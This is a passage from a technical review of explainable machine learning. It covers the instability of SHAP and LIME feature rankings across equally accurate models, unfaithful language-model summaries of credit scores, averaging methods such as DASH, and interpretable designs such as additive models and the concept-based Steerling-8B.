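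The two rankings also use different measures. A coefficient in a logistic regression shows the effect of having a default on file, while the average size of the SHAP scores also depends on how many people have one. In a linear model where a default adds 1 to the output and 10% of applicants have one, those applicants get a score of 0.9 and the rest get −0.1, so the average size is only 0.18. Part of the fall to 16th place may therefore reflect the change of measure. Retraining the stack without loan grade would test how much of the effect of defaults the grade had absorbed.

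### From scores to a written summary

In its last step, the system used phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to turn the scores into prose. Pratama and Tseng checked one summary in detail. The applicant was 34, rented their home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The stack gave a 94% probability of default.

| Feature | Score | Direction in the summary |
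|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The summary reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named and left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest score. One of the factors it named, age, appeared in the applicant's profile but was not among the four drivers in the prompt. The prompt gave a direction for each driver. Random word choice did not cause the errors, because the researchers had set the language model to choose the most probable word each time.

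Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's prior beliefs about credit overrode the scores. This could explain the error about the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not the error about income, because the usual belief that a high income lowers risk agrees with the score. The language model may instead have treated everything it mentioned as a reason for the "high risk" label. The variation in signs across applicants does not explain the errors either, because the prompt contained this applicant's own scores.

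Pratama and Tseng say that one summary from one small model cannot show how often such errors occur. It does show that careful instructions are not enough to prevent them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give evidence that the problem is not confined to phi-2. They had five language models explain unfavourable decisions by random forests, using 100 cases from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Particular feature values sometimes led the models to make plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, which therefore received less faithful explanations. Using a more faithful language model removed this gap.

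Software can catch many of these errors. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that every feature in the summary was in the prompt, that its direction matches its score, and that the summary names the most important feature. If a summary fails, the system can use a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a similar check. A language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, the system compares them with the SHAP table, and another component gives feedback on the errors.

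These checks compare the summary with the scores, so they cannot detect a score that misrepresents the stacked ensemble. In this case, the scores were a blend of SHAP and LIME.

### Stacks that learn from explanations

*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) builds explanations into the stack by giving the meta-model the Shapley values for each base model's prediction instead of the prediction itself. With 5 base models and 20 features, the meta-model receives 100 inputs instead of 5. It can still recover each prediction because of completeness, which means that the Shapley values sum to the prediction minus a fixed baseline.

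Garouani and colleagues compared this design with ordinary stacking on 29 datasets. On the 17 classification datasets, it was at least as accurate on 16 with a support vector machine as the meta-model, and on 14 with boosted trees. With the support vector machine, it was also more accurate on 11 of the 12 regression datasets. The Shapley values give the meta-model more detail about each case, which may account for the improvement. A comparison with a stack that also passes the original features to the meta-model would show whether the Shapley values add anything beyond those features.

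They describe the result as "inherently explainable", but naming the inputs after features does not make the meta-model simple. Boosted trees with 100 inputs still need a post-hoc explanation, which would explain the output in terms of Shapley values rather than the original features. Suppose a base model returns $x_1x_2$. With a baseline of zero, each feature's Shapley value is $x_1x_2/2$. If the meta-model doubles the value for $x_2$ and ignores the value for $x_1$, the stack returns $x_1x_2$. A meta-level explanation would give all the credit to $x_2$, although the output depends just as much on $x_1$.

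Garouani and colleagues' main evidence for explainability is that the important features matched what experts would expect, which tests whether the explanations are plausible but not whether they are faithful to the model.

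## Do equally accurate models get the same explanation?

A developer who retrains a model with a new random seed may get one that predicts just as well but has a different explanation. When many models predict about equally well but compute differently, researchers call it model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect.

Correlated features are a common cause. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two standardised measurements of a tumour with a correlation of $\rho=0.98$, and the outcome is their average plus random noise with a variance of 1. A model that puts weight $w$ on $x_1$ and $1-w$ on $x_2$ has a mean squared error of

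$$1+2(1-\rho)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The table gives the interventional Shapley values for a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both measurements.

| Model | Mean squared error | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1.00 | ½ | ½ |
| $x_2$ | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |

A 1% difference in error is too small to notice on most test sets, so minor details of training can determine which feature gets the weight. Conditional Shapley values vary less between models because they depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs. They are 0.51 and 0.49 for the first model and 0.49 and 0.51 for the third, so the top feature still changes.

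### Explaining a model and explaining the data

The scores of 1 and 0 are correct for the model that uses only $x_1$, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that $x_2$ has nothing to do with the tumour. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. One such paper claimed that SHAP had revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction.

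Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features. They checked whether the explanations gave each effect the right sign, ranked the effects correctly and identified the largest ones. The explanations often got even the signs wrong, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew. Problems remained when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

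Part of the reason is that the sign of a SHAP score depends on whether the feature is above or below its average, which has nothing to do with multiplicity. In a linear model with independent features, dividing the score by the feature's distance from its average recovers the feature's effect. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, but neither remedy was fully reliable. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses about the data, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

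### Why no single ranking can suit every model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, proves that a ranking of correlated features cannot have three desirable properties at once:

- **Faithful.** If a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
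- **Complete.** The ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of scores.

The proof assumes only that two of the possible models, $f$ and $f'$, give features $j$ and $k$ opposite orders:

1. Suppose that $f$ gives $j$ the higher score and $f'$ gives $k$ the higher score.
2. A complete ranking has to choose. Say it puts $j$ above $k$.
3. A stable ranking keeps this order for $f'$.
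4. A ranking that is faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. Choosing $k$ in step 2 leads to the same problem with $f$.

This nearly restates the assumption, since one list can't match two models that disagree. A better attribution method therefore can't solve the problem if the models differ. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, in contrast, concerns what we can learn from scores about a single model.

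The assumption is plausible when two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping their roles in a model gives another that is just as accurate. High correlation alone is not enough. In a set of Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and always ranked higher.

### How uneven the scores become

For boosted trees, the same work derives how much more importance one of two correlated features receives. Once a tree has split on $x_1$, most of what $x_2$ could add to later trees has gone, and only a share $1-\rho^2$ of its variance is new information. The derivation therefore assumes that out of $T$ splits, the two features receive

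$$\frac{T}{2-\rho^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}.$$

It also assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The ratio of the two scores is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of $\rho=0.8$, the feature chosen first gets about 74 of 100 splits and the other gets 26, a ratio of 2.8. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

At high correlations, split counts in real boosted models are much less uneven than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with the average split-count ratio in XGBoost models whose features came in correlated groups of five.

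| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |

One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, splitting at the average captures $2/\pi$ of the variance, or about 64%. With $\rho^2$ replaced by $0.6\rho^2$, the formula fits the one-split trees fairly well, but not trees of depth 10, where the ratio is above 2 even at a low correlation.

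The trees in a random forest are trained independently, so one tree's splits don't affect the others. With many trees, two interchangeable features should receive nearly the same number of splits, which puts their ratio close to 1. The impossibility still applies to forests because two nearly equal scores can easily swap order.

The results therefore need different assumptions:

| Result | What it assumes |
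|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | Two possible models order a pair of features differently |
| Any fixed order is wrong for half the models | The above, and training that treats the two features alike |
| Ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ for boosted trees | The split counts above, and importance proportional to splits |
| Ratio near 1 for random forests | An informal argument about independent trees |

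Lean, a proof checker, confirmed the first three results. This guarantees that the ratio follows from the assumed split counts, but real boosted trees may not have those counts.

### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

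A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one of its correlated pairs is unstable, and it may have hundreds of pairs, so the figure does not mean that most of a typical ranking changes. The figure also depends on random sampling during training, since each model in the survey used random samples of the rows and columns. When the researchers turned this sampling off in another experiment, XGBoost produced the same ranking for every seed. A company that trains XGBoost without sampling will see no instability until its data or settings change.

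The Wisconsin Breast Cancer data contain 30 measurements of tumours. Two of them, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% were unstable when each model had its own training and test data, and 23% were unstable when the data were fixed and only the seed changed.

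Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs changing order in more than 10% of comparisons. Recalculating a single network's KernelSHAP scores with new random samples made only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks.

### Retraining the same kind of model

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied networks that shared an architecture and training data but differed in random seed, data order or dropout rate (how often training temporarily switches off units). For each pair of networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. Their consistency score is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The score was 0.33 for SHAP explanations of networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, and below 0.1 for small networks that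 recognise handwritten digits.

This measure is very strict. If a corner pixel always scored 0.01 for one network and 0 for the other, the consistency would be 0 even if the maps were otherwise identical. Watson and colleagues also report a consistency of 0.94 for a support vector machine on the digits, which is unsurprising because the training problem has essentially one best solution for a given dataset.

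Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in which units dropout switched off. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best in the pool, and then asked three questions:

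- How many networks are nearly as good as the best one?
- On what share of test cases do at least two of these networks predict different classes?
- When two networks predict the same class, how many of their top features do they share?

For the third question, they used the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Of the three sources of randomness, changing the starting weights generally produced the fewest networks near the best accuracy on three tabular datasets, yet the explanations of those networks had the fewest top features in common. Their predictions also often disagreed more. So having many good models doesn't mean that their explanations will differ. On two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference to the explanations. Fixing all three sources would make an explanation repeatable, but the choice of starting weights would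 still be arbitrary.

### Two explanations or a continuous range?

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) retrained models 1,000 times on each of several splits of the data and grouped their SHAP explanations into clusters. Even for logistic regression, which people usually consider easy to interpret, the explanations fell into two clusters in all ten splits on both the breast cancer data and the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The models in the two clusters had similar accuracy. The runs differed in the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. When the strength was fixed, all the explanations fell into one cluster.

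The clusters are weaker evidence of two distinct explanations than they appear. On the breast cancer data, the explanations move along a smooth arc as the regularisation changes. Unless the explanations were nearly identical, the clustering procedure tried only two to eight clusters, so it would have split even a continuous range into at least two groups.

Bensmail also argues that regularisation does not account for the clusters, because each cluster contains runs from the full range of regularisation strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the study's design, because training was deterministic and the data in each split were fixed. Two runs with the same strength should therefore have produced the same model and explanation.

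The models do differ, however. In one split, a model from one cluster gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of being malignant, while a model from the other gave it 4%. Faithful explanations of those two predictions should differ. Explanations of random forests also formed two dense groups within a single split, although the forests' predictions for individual patients often differed little.

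*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It used formal verification to confirm that several decision-making policies behaved identically in a given environment, then found that their feature attributions differed. When conditions changed, the policies behaved differently. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ would also behave differently if a new scanner distorted only one of the two measurements. Different explanations of models that currently agree can therefore be a useful warning that the models may disagree when conditions change.

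### Trees, linear models and networks

Explanations can differ even more between different kinds of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four types of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using three random seeds. The study compared SHAP explanations only where all five models predicted the same class, which was about 68% of cases. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation between explanations was 0.676 for two tree ensembles and 0.415 for a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

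When predicting income from census data, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. The relationship feature records whether a person is a husband or a wife, so it carries much of the same information as sex. An auditor who looked for sex among the top features would raise a concern only about the logistic regression.

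The gap between 0.676 and 0.415 has at least two other possible causes. Two models can predict the same class with very different probabilities, such as 51% and 99%, and then their explanations should differ. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so every comparison between the two kinds of model also compared two SHAP methods. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both kinds of model on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078, which Thackshanaramana attributes to LIME's use of linear approximations.

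In a further experiment with a fixed data split, the correlation was 1.000 between XGBoost models with different seeds and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that training randomness explains none of the gap. But the seed has no effect on XGBoost unless it samples rows or columns, so the study may have compared identical models.

A separate comparison included neural networks:

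| Models compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 |
| Two tree models | 0.717 |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 |
| Neural network and linear model | 0.509 |

The explanations for two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those for a network and a tree model. The kind of model matters, but retraining a network changes its explanation almost as much as switching to a tree model.

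### Averaging over many models

If the order of two features depends on chance, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends training many models and averaging their feature scores, a method it calls DASH. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model did not help (the rate was 18.8%), because the variation comes from training.

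*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a fuller version of DASH. The method trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and lets each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features. It drops the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that use the features in different ways, and averages their SHAP values. On the breast cancer data, this raised the stability of the feature ranking from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 means repeated runs give the same ranking. Simply averaging models with different seeds reached 0.862, so most of the gain came from using independent models.

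Training one larger model lowered stability. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, a single model with about 15,000 trees had a stability of 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary model and about 0.977 for both kinds of averaging. In boosting, more trees give the feature chosen first more chances to increase its lead.

The number of models required depends on how different the features really are. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' scores over all possible models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Averaging $M$ models reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt M$. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time,

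$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta$ is about 0.15 of $\sigma$, so about 120 models are needed. With averages over 25 models, the order of these two features still changed 29.8% of the time. With averages over 50 models, the reported rate was zero, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they could probably compute only one such average.

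If two features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models can establish an order. The correct result is a tie, which gives up the third property in the theorem. Averaging over a finite number of models will almost never produce exactly equal scores, so an analyst needs a rule for declaring ties. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests declaring a tie when the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

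### What an averaged explanation describes

The average explanation may also fail to describe the model that makes the decisions. If a hospital uses the model $x_1$ but reports the average scores of ½ and ½, patients will wrongly think that $x_2$ affected their results. Bensmail found that the average of all the explanations lay in a region with few or no models, and calls such an average a "ghost explanation".

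This is a serious problem for individual decisions. In a simulated lending system from *The Attribution Impossibility*, the main reason for rejection changed for 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants depending on which of 25 models was used. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable main reason, but that reason could be wrong for the single model a lender had used to reject them. The paper recommends the averaged ranking for regulatory reports and, for debugging a deployed model, that model's own SHAP values with a warning about their instability. The model's own values seem the better choice for rejection notices too, with the same warning.

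A lender could avoid the conflict by making decisions with the average of the models. The averaged SHAP values would then describe the deployed ensemble exactly, provided that the ensemble averages raw outputs and the analyst keeps the signs. The basic form of DASH averages the scores' absolute values instead. For an ensemble of the models $x_1$ and $x_2-x_1$, it would give $x_1$ a score of 1 at the input $(1,1)$, even though $x_1$ cancels out of the ensemble's output. It therefore measures how much the individual models use a feature, rather than how much the ensemble does.

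Direct evidence on ensembles of networks is less encouraging. Watson and colleagues found a consistency of 0.337 for an ensemble of three chest X-ray networks, against 0.333 for a single network, although the ensemble was more accurate. On handwritten digits, an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.22, while similar single networks scored 0. These results do not rule out a benefit from larger ensembles. Averaging three independent sets of scores reduces their random variation by only about 42%, and the X-ray ensemble took a vote instead of averaging its members' outputs. The consistency measure is also too strict to detect a moderate improvement.

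### Averaging over methods

Averaging different methods' explanations of one model is harder to justify, because the methods may be measuring different things. Ragodos and colleagues found that combining SHAP with LIME did not bring explanations closer to the true effects in the data. In the credit-scoring stack, averaging SHAP and LIME produced a ranking that matched neither method's.

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues examined when combining explanations fails for image networks. They used ten attribution methods to rank the patches of each image, combined the rankings, and covered the 20 highest-ranked patches. If the combined ranking is good, covering those patches should leave the network with low accuracy. They compared simple averaging with several voting rules, including the Borda count, which gives each patch points based on its position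 in each ranking.

| Explanation | Accuracy left, ImageNet photographs | Accuracy left, skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, selected methods | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Simple averaging did worse than the best single method on both datasets. Xu and colleagues explain this with the assumption behind the voting rules, which is that each ranking $\pi$ is a noisy copy of one true ranking $\pi^*$:

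$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\,d(\pi,\pi^*)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings, and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. A method whose errors do not follow this pattern can make the combined ranking less accurate. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only a set of top methods whose distances from the combined ranking fitted the formula. Voting among these methods then beat the best single method on this test.

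The improvement may come from dropping poor methods rather than from satisfying the formula. Averaging the scores of only the selected methods would help separate these two possibilities, but the published results include simple averaging only for all ten methods. The advantage also depended on the measure. On ImageNet, covering the best single method's patches left 34% of predictions unchanged, compared with 37% for the selected Borda count, so the single method was better by that measure.

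## Can a model be trained so that its explanations are reliable?

The methods discussed so far produce explanations after training, for models that were not designed to provide them. A developer can instead choose a model whose structure provides the explanation, or make good explanations one of the goals of training.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models that people can read directly, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A post-hoc explanation that matched a complex model on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the people affected cannot tell whether their own case is one of them. Rudin also argues that simple models are not much less accurate than complex ones when the features are meaningful. Many different models often predict about equally well, so at least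 one of them may be simple.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) measured the difference in faithfulness on three credit and loan datasets. The models were sets of rules, and each explanation gave a condition meant to guarantee the model's decision. A false positive is a case that meets the condition but gets a different decision. Explanations taken from the rules produced no false positives, while LIME's rate ranged from 3% to 20%. The test is harsh on LIME, which estimates weights and isn't designed to guarantee a decision, but a rejected applicant might well read its output as a guarantee.

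Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, mention two replies to Rudin. One is that interpretable models may lose too much accuracy, especially compared with large pretrained models. The other is that post-hoc methods are already widely used, with more than 6 million downloads of the SHAP package in one month of early 2023. Wide use is a good reason to study these methods, but it doesn't justify choosing a complex model for a new system. Whether an interpretable model loses too much accuracy depends on the data.

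### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Predicted risk might fall steeply as income rises to $40,000 and then level off, whatever the applicant's other features. The score of each feature is its height on the curve minus the average height over the baseline:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

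This is the exact interventional Shapley value. The order in which the features are added makes no difference, and the effect of removing two features together equals the sum of their separate effects.

The curves are more useful than the scores, because they also show how the output would respond to a change in a feature.

For yes-or-no predictions, the contributions usually add up in log odds rather than in probability. If an applicant starts at log odds of −3, a feature that adds 2 raises the probability from 5% to 27%, and a second feature that adds 2 raises it to 73%. Even exact scores describe only the model, and equally accurate additive models can divide the weight between correlated features differently.

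Additive models cannot represent interactions. The best additive approximation to the model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is on is a constant ½, which is useless. Adding terms for pairs of features solves this case:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) use boosted trees to learn the curves and usually add a limited number of feature pairs. People can view each pair's effect as a heat map instead of splitting it between two scores. But pairs can miss interactions among three or more features. If a model returns 1 when an odd number of three features are on, knowing any two of them doesn't help predict the output, and the best approximation with pairs is again ½. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by such high-order interactions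 but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

### The accuracy gap on tabular data

*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on real tabular datasets and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about 91% of datasets. *xRFM* (2025) reports ratings that include EBMs:

| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method's error |
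|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon, which builds large ensembles automatically | 1501 | 6.7% |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1372 | 11.7% |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | 1296 | 14.0% |
| EBM, default settings | 1238 | 15.2% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1198 | 15.0% |

By these ratings, tuned XGBoost should beat a tuned EBM on about 61% of datasets, while an EBM with default settings should beat default XGBoost on about 56%. Averaging several EBMs doesn't have to make them harder to explain. For regression, the average of several additive models is also an additive model, and each of its curves is the average of the corresponding curves in the original models, but averaging probabilities does not preserve this additive structure.

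The gap has since widened, because the most accurate methods for tabular data are now large networks trained in advance on many datasets. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the strongest version of one such network leads tuned XGBoost by 397 points. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a leading boosted ensemble, on 13 of 14 loan default datasets. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports even higher ratings for newer networks.

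However, Elo ratings are based on wins, and the margins can be small. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score over 49 classification datasets was 0.854, against 0.828 for XGBoost. Whether a gap this size matters depends on the decision. Some complex models gain even less, such as the credit-risk stack that barely outperformed a random forest.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one, and measuring the gain from each step. The choice among interpretable models also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted quantities best. Models designed to be as small as possible took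 significantly longer to train.

This evidence supports Rudin's view for many tabular problems, but not as a universal rule. A lender who gives up a few tenths of a percentage point of accuracy gets curves that an auditor can check in full. A hospital might reasonably refuse the same trade if the complex model detected more cancers.

### A language model built around concepts

A model that simply added up a separate effect for each word would be a poor language model, because the meaning of a word depends on the others. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put an additive step near the output instead. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions:

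- **Agreement.** The scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model's training included the kinds of states that the interventions create.

Greying out pixels breaks the validity condition for an ordinary image classifier, because its training images had no grey patches. The choice of interventions also matters, because scores that are exact when features are removed one at a time can be wrong when several are removed together.

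Madsen and colleagues trained the model to restore randomly chosen tokens that they had replaced with a mask, so that words could validly be removed from its input. Masked tokens are therefore part of its normal input, whereas most language models learn only to predict the next token and have no standard way to represent a missing one.

To explain outputs in terms of concepts, the researchers first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The model estimates how strongly each concept is present, $k_i$, and multiplies it by a learned vector $K_i$. It also learns about three times as many unlabelled concepts, with strengths $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$. A residual $\varepsilon$ contains whatever remains of the network's internal state $h$:

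$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

The last layer is linear, so the logit of a token $y$ with output weights $W_y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_iK_i^{\top}W_y+\sum_j u_jU_j^{\top}W_y+\varepsilon^{\top}W_y.$$

Deleting a concept from this sum changes the logit by exactly that concept's term. But the equation alone guarantees very little, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder and would make it hold even if the concept strengths were random numbers.

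The extra training goals give the concepts a real role. One rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, another trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labels miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. The researchers also randomly dropped the residual during training so the model could not rely on it.

### How faithful the concept scores are

Madsen and colleagues measured the results after each stage of training.

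| Measure | Pretraining | Further training on selected data | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts' share of the output (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between labels and the words they promote, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

A share of 0.89 counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts, and it is calculated from the absolute values of their contributions and the residual, so it does not mean that named concepts explain 89% of an output. If the labelled concepts contribute 5, the unlabelled ones −4 and the residual 1, the share is 9/10, or 0.9, although the residual is half of the total of 2.

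The labels seem reasonable. In a blind test, people rated how well different labels fitted the words associated with a concept. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, labels written by other people 3.50, and the labels of similar but incorrect concepts 2.72. A good label can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of deleting the concept, but the label would mislead the reader.

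The concept scores also explain only the last step, from concepts to output, and not why the network detected those concepts. This mattered in a steering experiment, where Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to earlier layers to make the model write about that concept. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never activated, however strong the addition. They attribute this to a failure of validity, because pretraining had never included such additions. Four short phases of training with them raised a combined score for relevance and quality from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2, compared with an otherwise identical run.

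The scores for input words have weaker support. Steerling-8B computes them with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. Masks and words both occurred in training, but the blends of the two along the path between them did not. None of the main interpretability measures tests whether these scores predict the effect of masking a word. Masking the word and running the model again would measure that effect directly.

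### What the language model costs

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept step to measure how much error it adds, with computing that varied by three orders of magnitude. As computing increased, prediction error fell slightly faster in the models with the concept step, so the added error did not grow. Part of this pattern comes from the smallest models, in which the concept step takes up most of the parameters (about 89% at 10 million parameters, against 4% in Steerling-8B). The researchers describe the added error as small and fixed, but their data do not show how large it would be for a leading model.

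Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged 57.8%, with scores from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concept step, because the models also differ in training data and computing. All the comparison models are also far behind today's best. The work shows that a useful language model can have this structure, but choosing it today means giving up a great deal of capability.

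### Training explanation methods to agree

Another approach keeps an ordinary network but trains it so that different explanation methods give similar scores. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards agreement between two methods, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $p$ is the correlation between the scores, and $s$ is the correlation between their rankings. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much agreement matters relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ balances the two correlations. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement.)

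The two methods were the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the experiments used small networks trained on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods that were not part of the loss. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

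Training might have produced this agreement by making the explanations meaningless. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random column among the top five features in 11.8% of cases for ordinary networks and 9.1% for networks trained so that their explanations agree. The explanations could therefore still separate useful features from useless ones.

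The training also made the networks more nearly linear. This is a legitimate way to make explanations agree, because a nearly linear model is easier to describe with one score per feature. But linearity cannot account for all of the improvement, since penalising large weights made the networks similarly linear but hardly improved agreement.

Later work has trained models for other properties of explanations. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) penalises a model when its explanations differ from the words that people highlighted. This rewards plausibility, so a match with the highlights is no longer independent evidence that the model uses those words. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) penalises differences between the SHAP values of similar inputs. This may reduce noise, but it could also suppress real interactions, such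 as the way the effect of smoking on predicted insurance charges depends on BMI.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines several such penalties for image models. One trains the model to answer correctly from only part of the input, which helps with validity because reduced inputs then resemble the training data.

### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

Explanation methods can agree perfectly and still mislead. Consider

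$$f(t)=t+\sin^2(\pi t)$$

at $t=1$, with a baseline of 0. The slope at the input is 1, the average slope from the baseline is 1, and replacing the input with the baseline lowers the output by 1. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value therefore all give a score of 1. Someone who took this to mean that halving $t$ would halve the output would be wrong, because the output would rise from 1 to 1.5.

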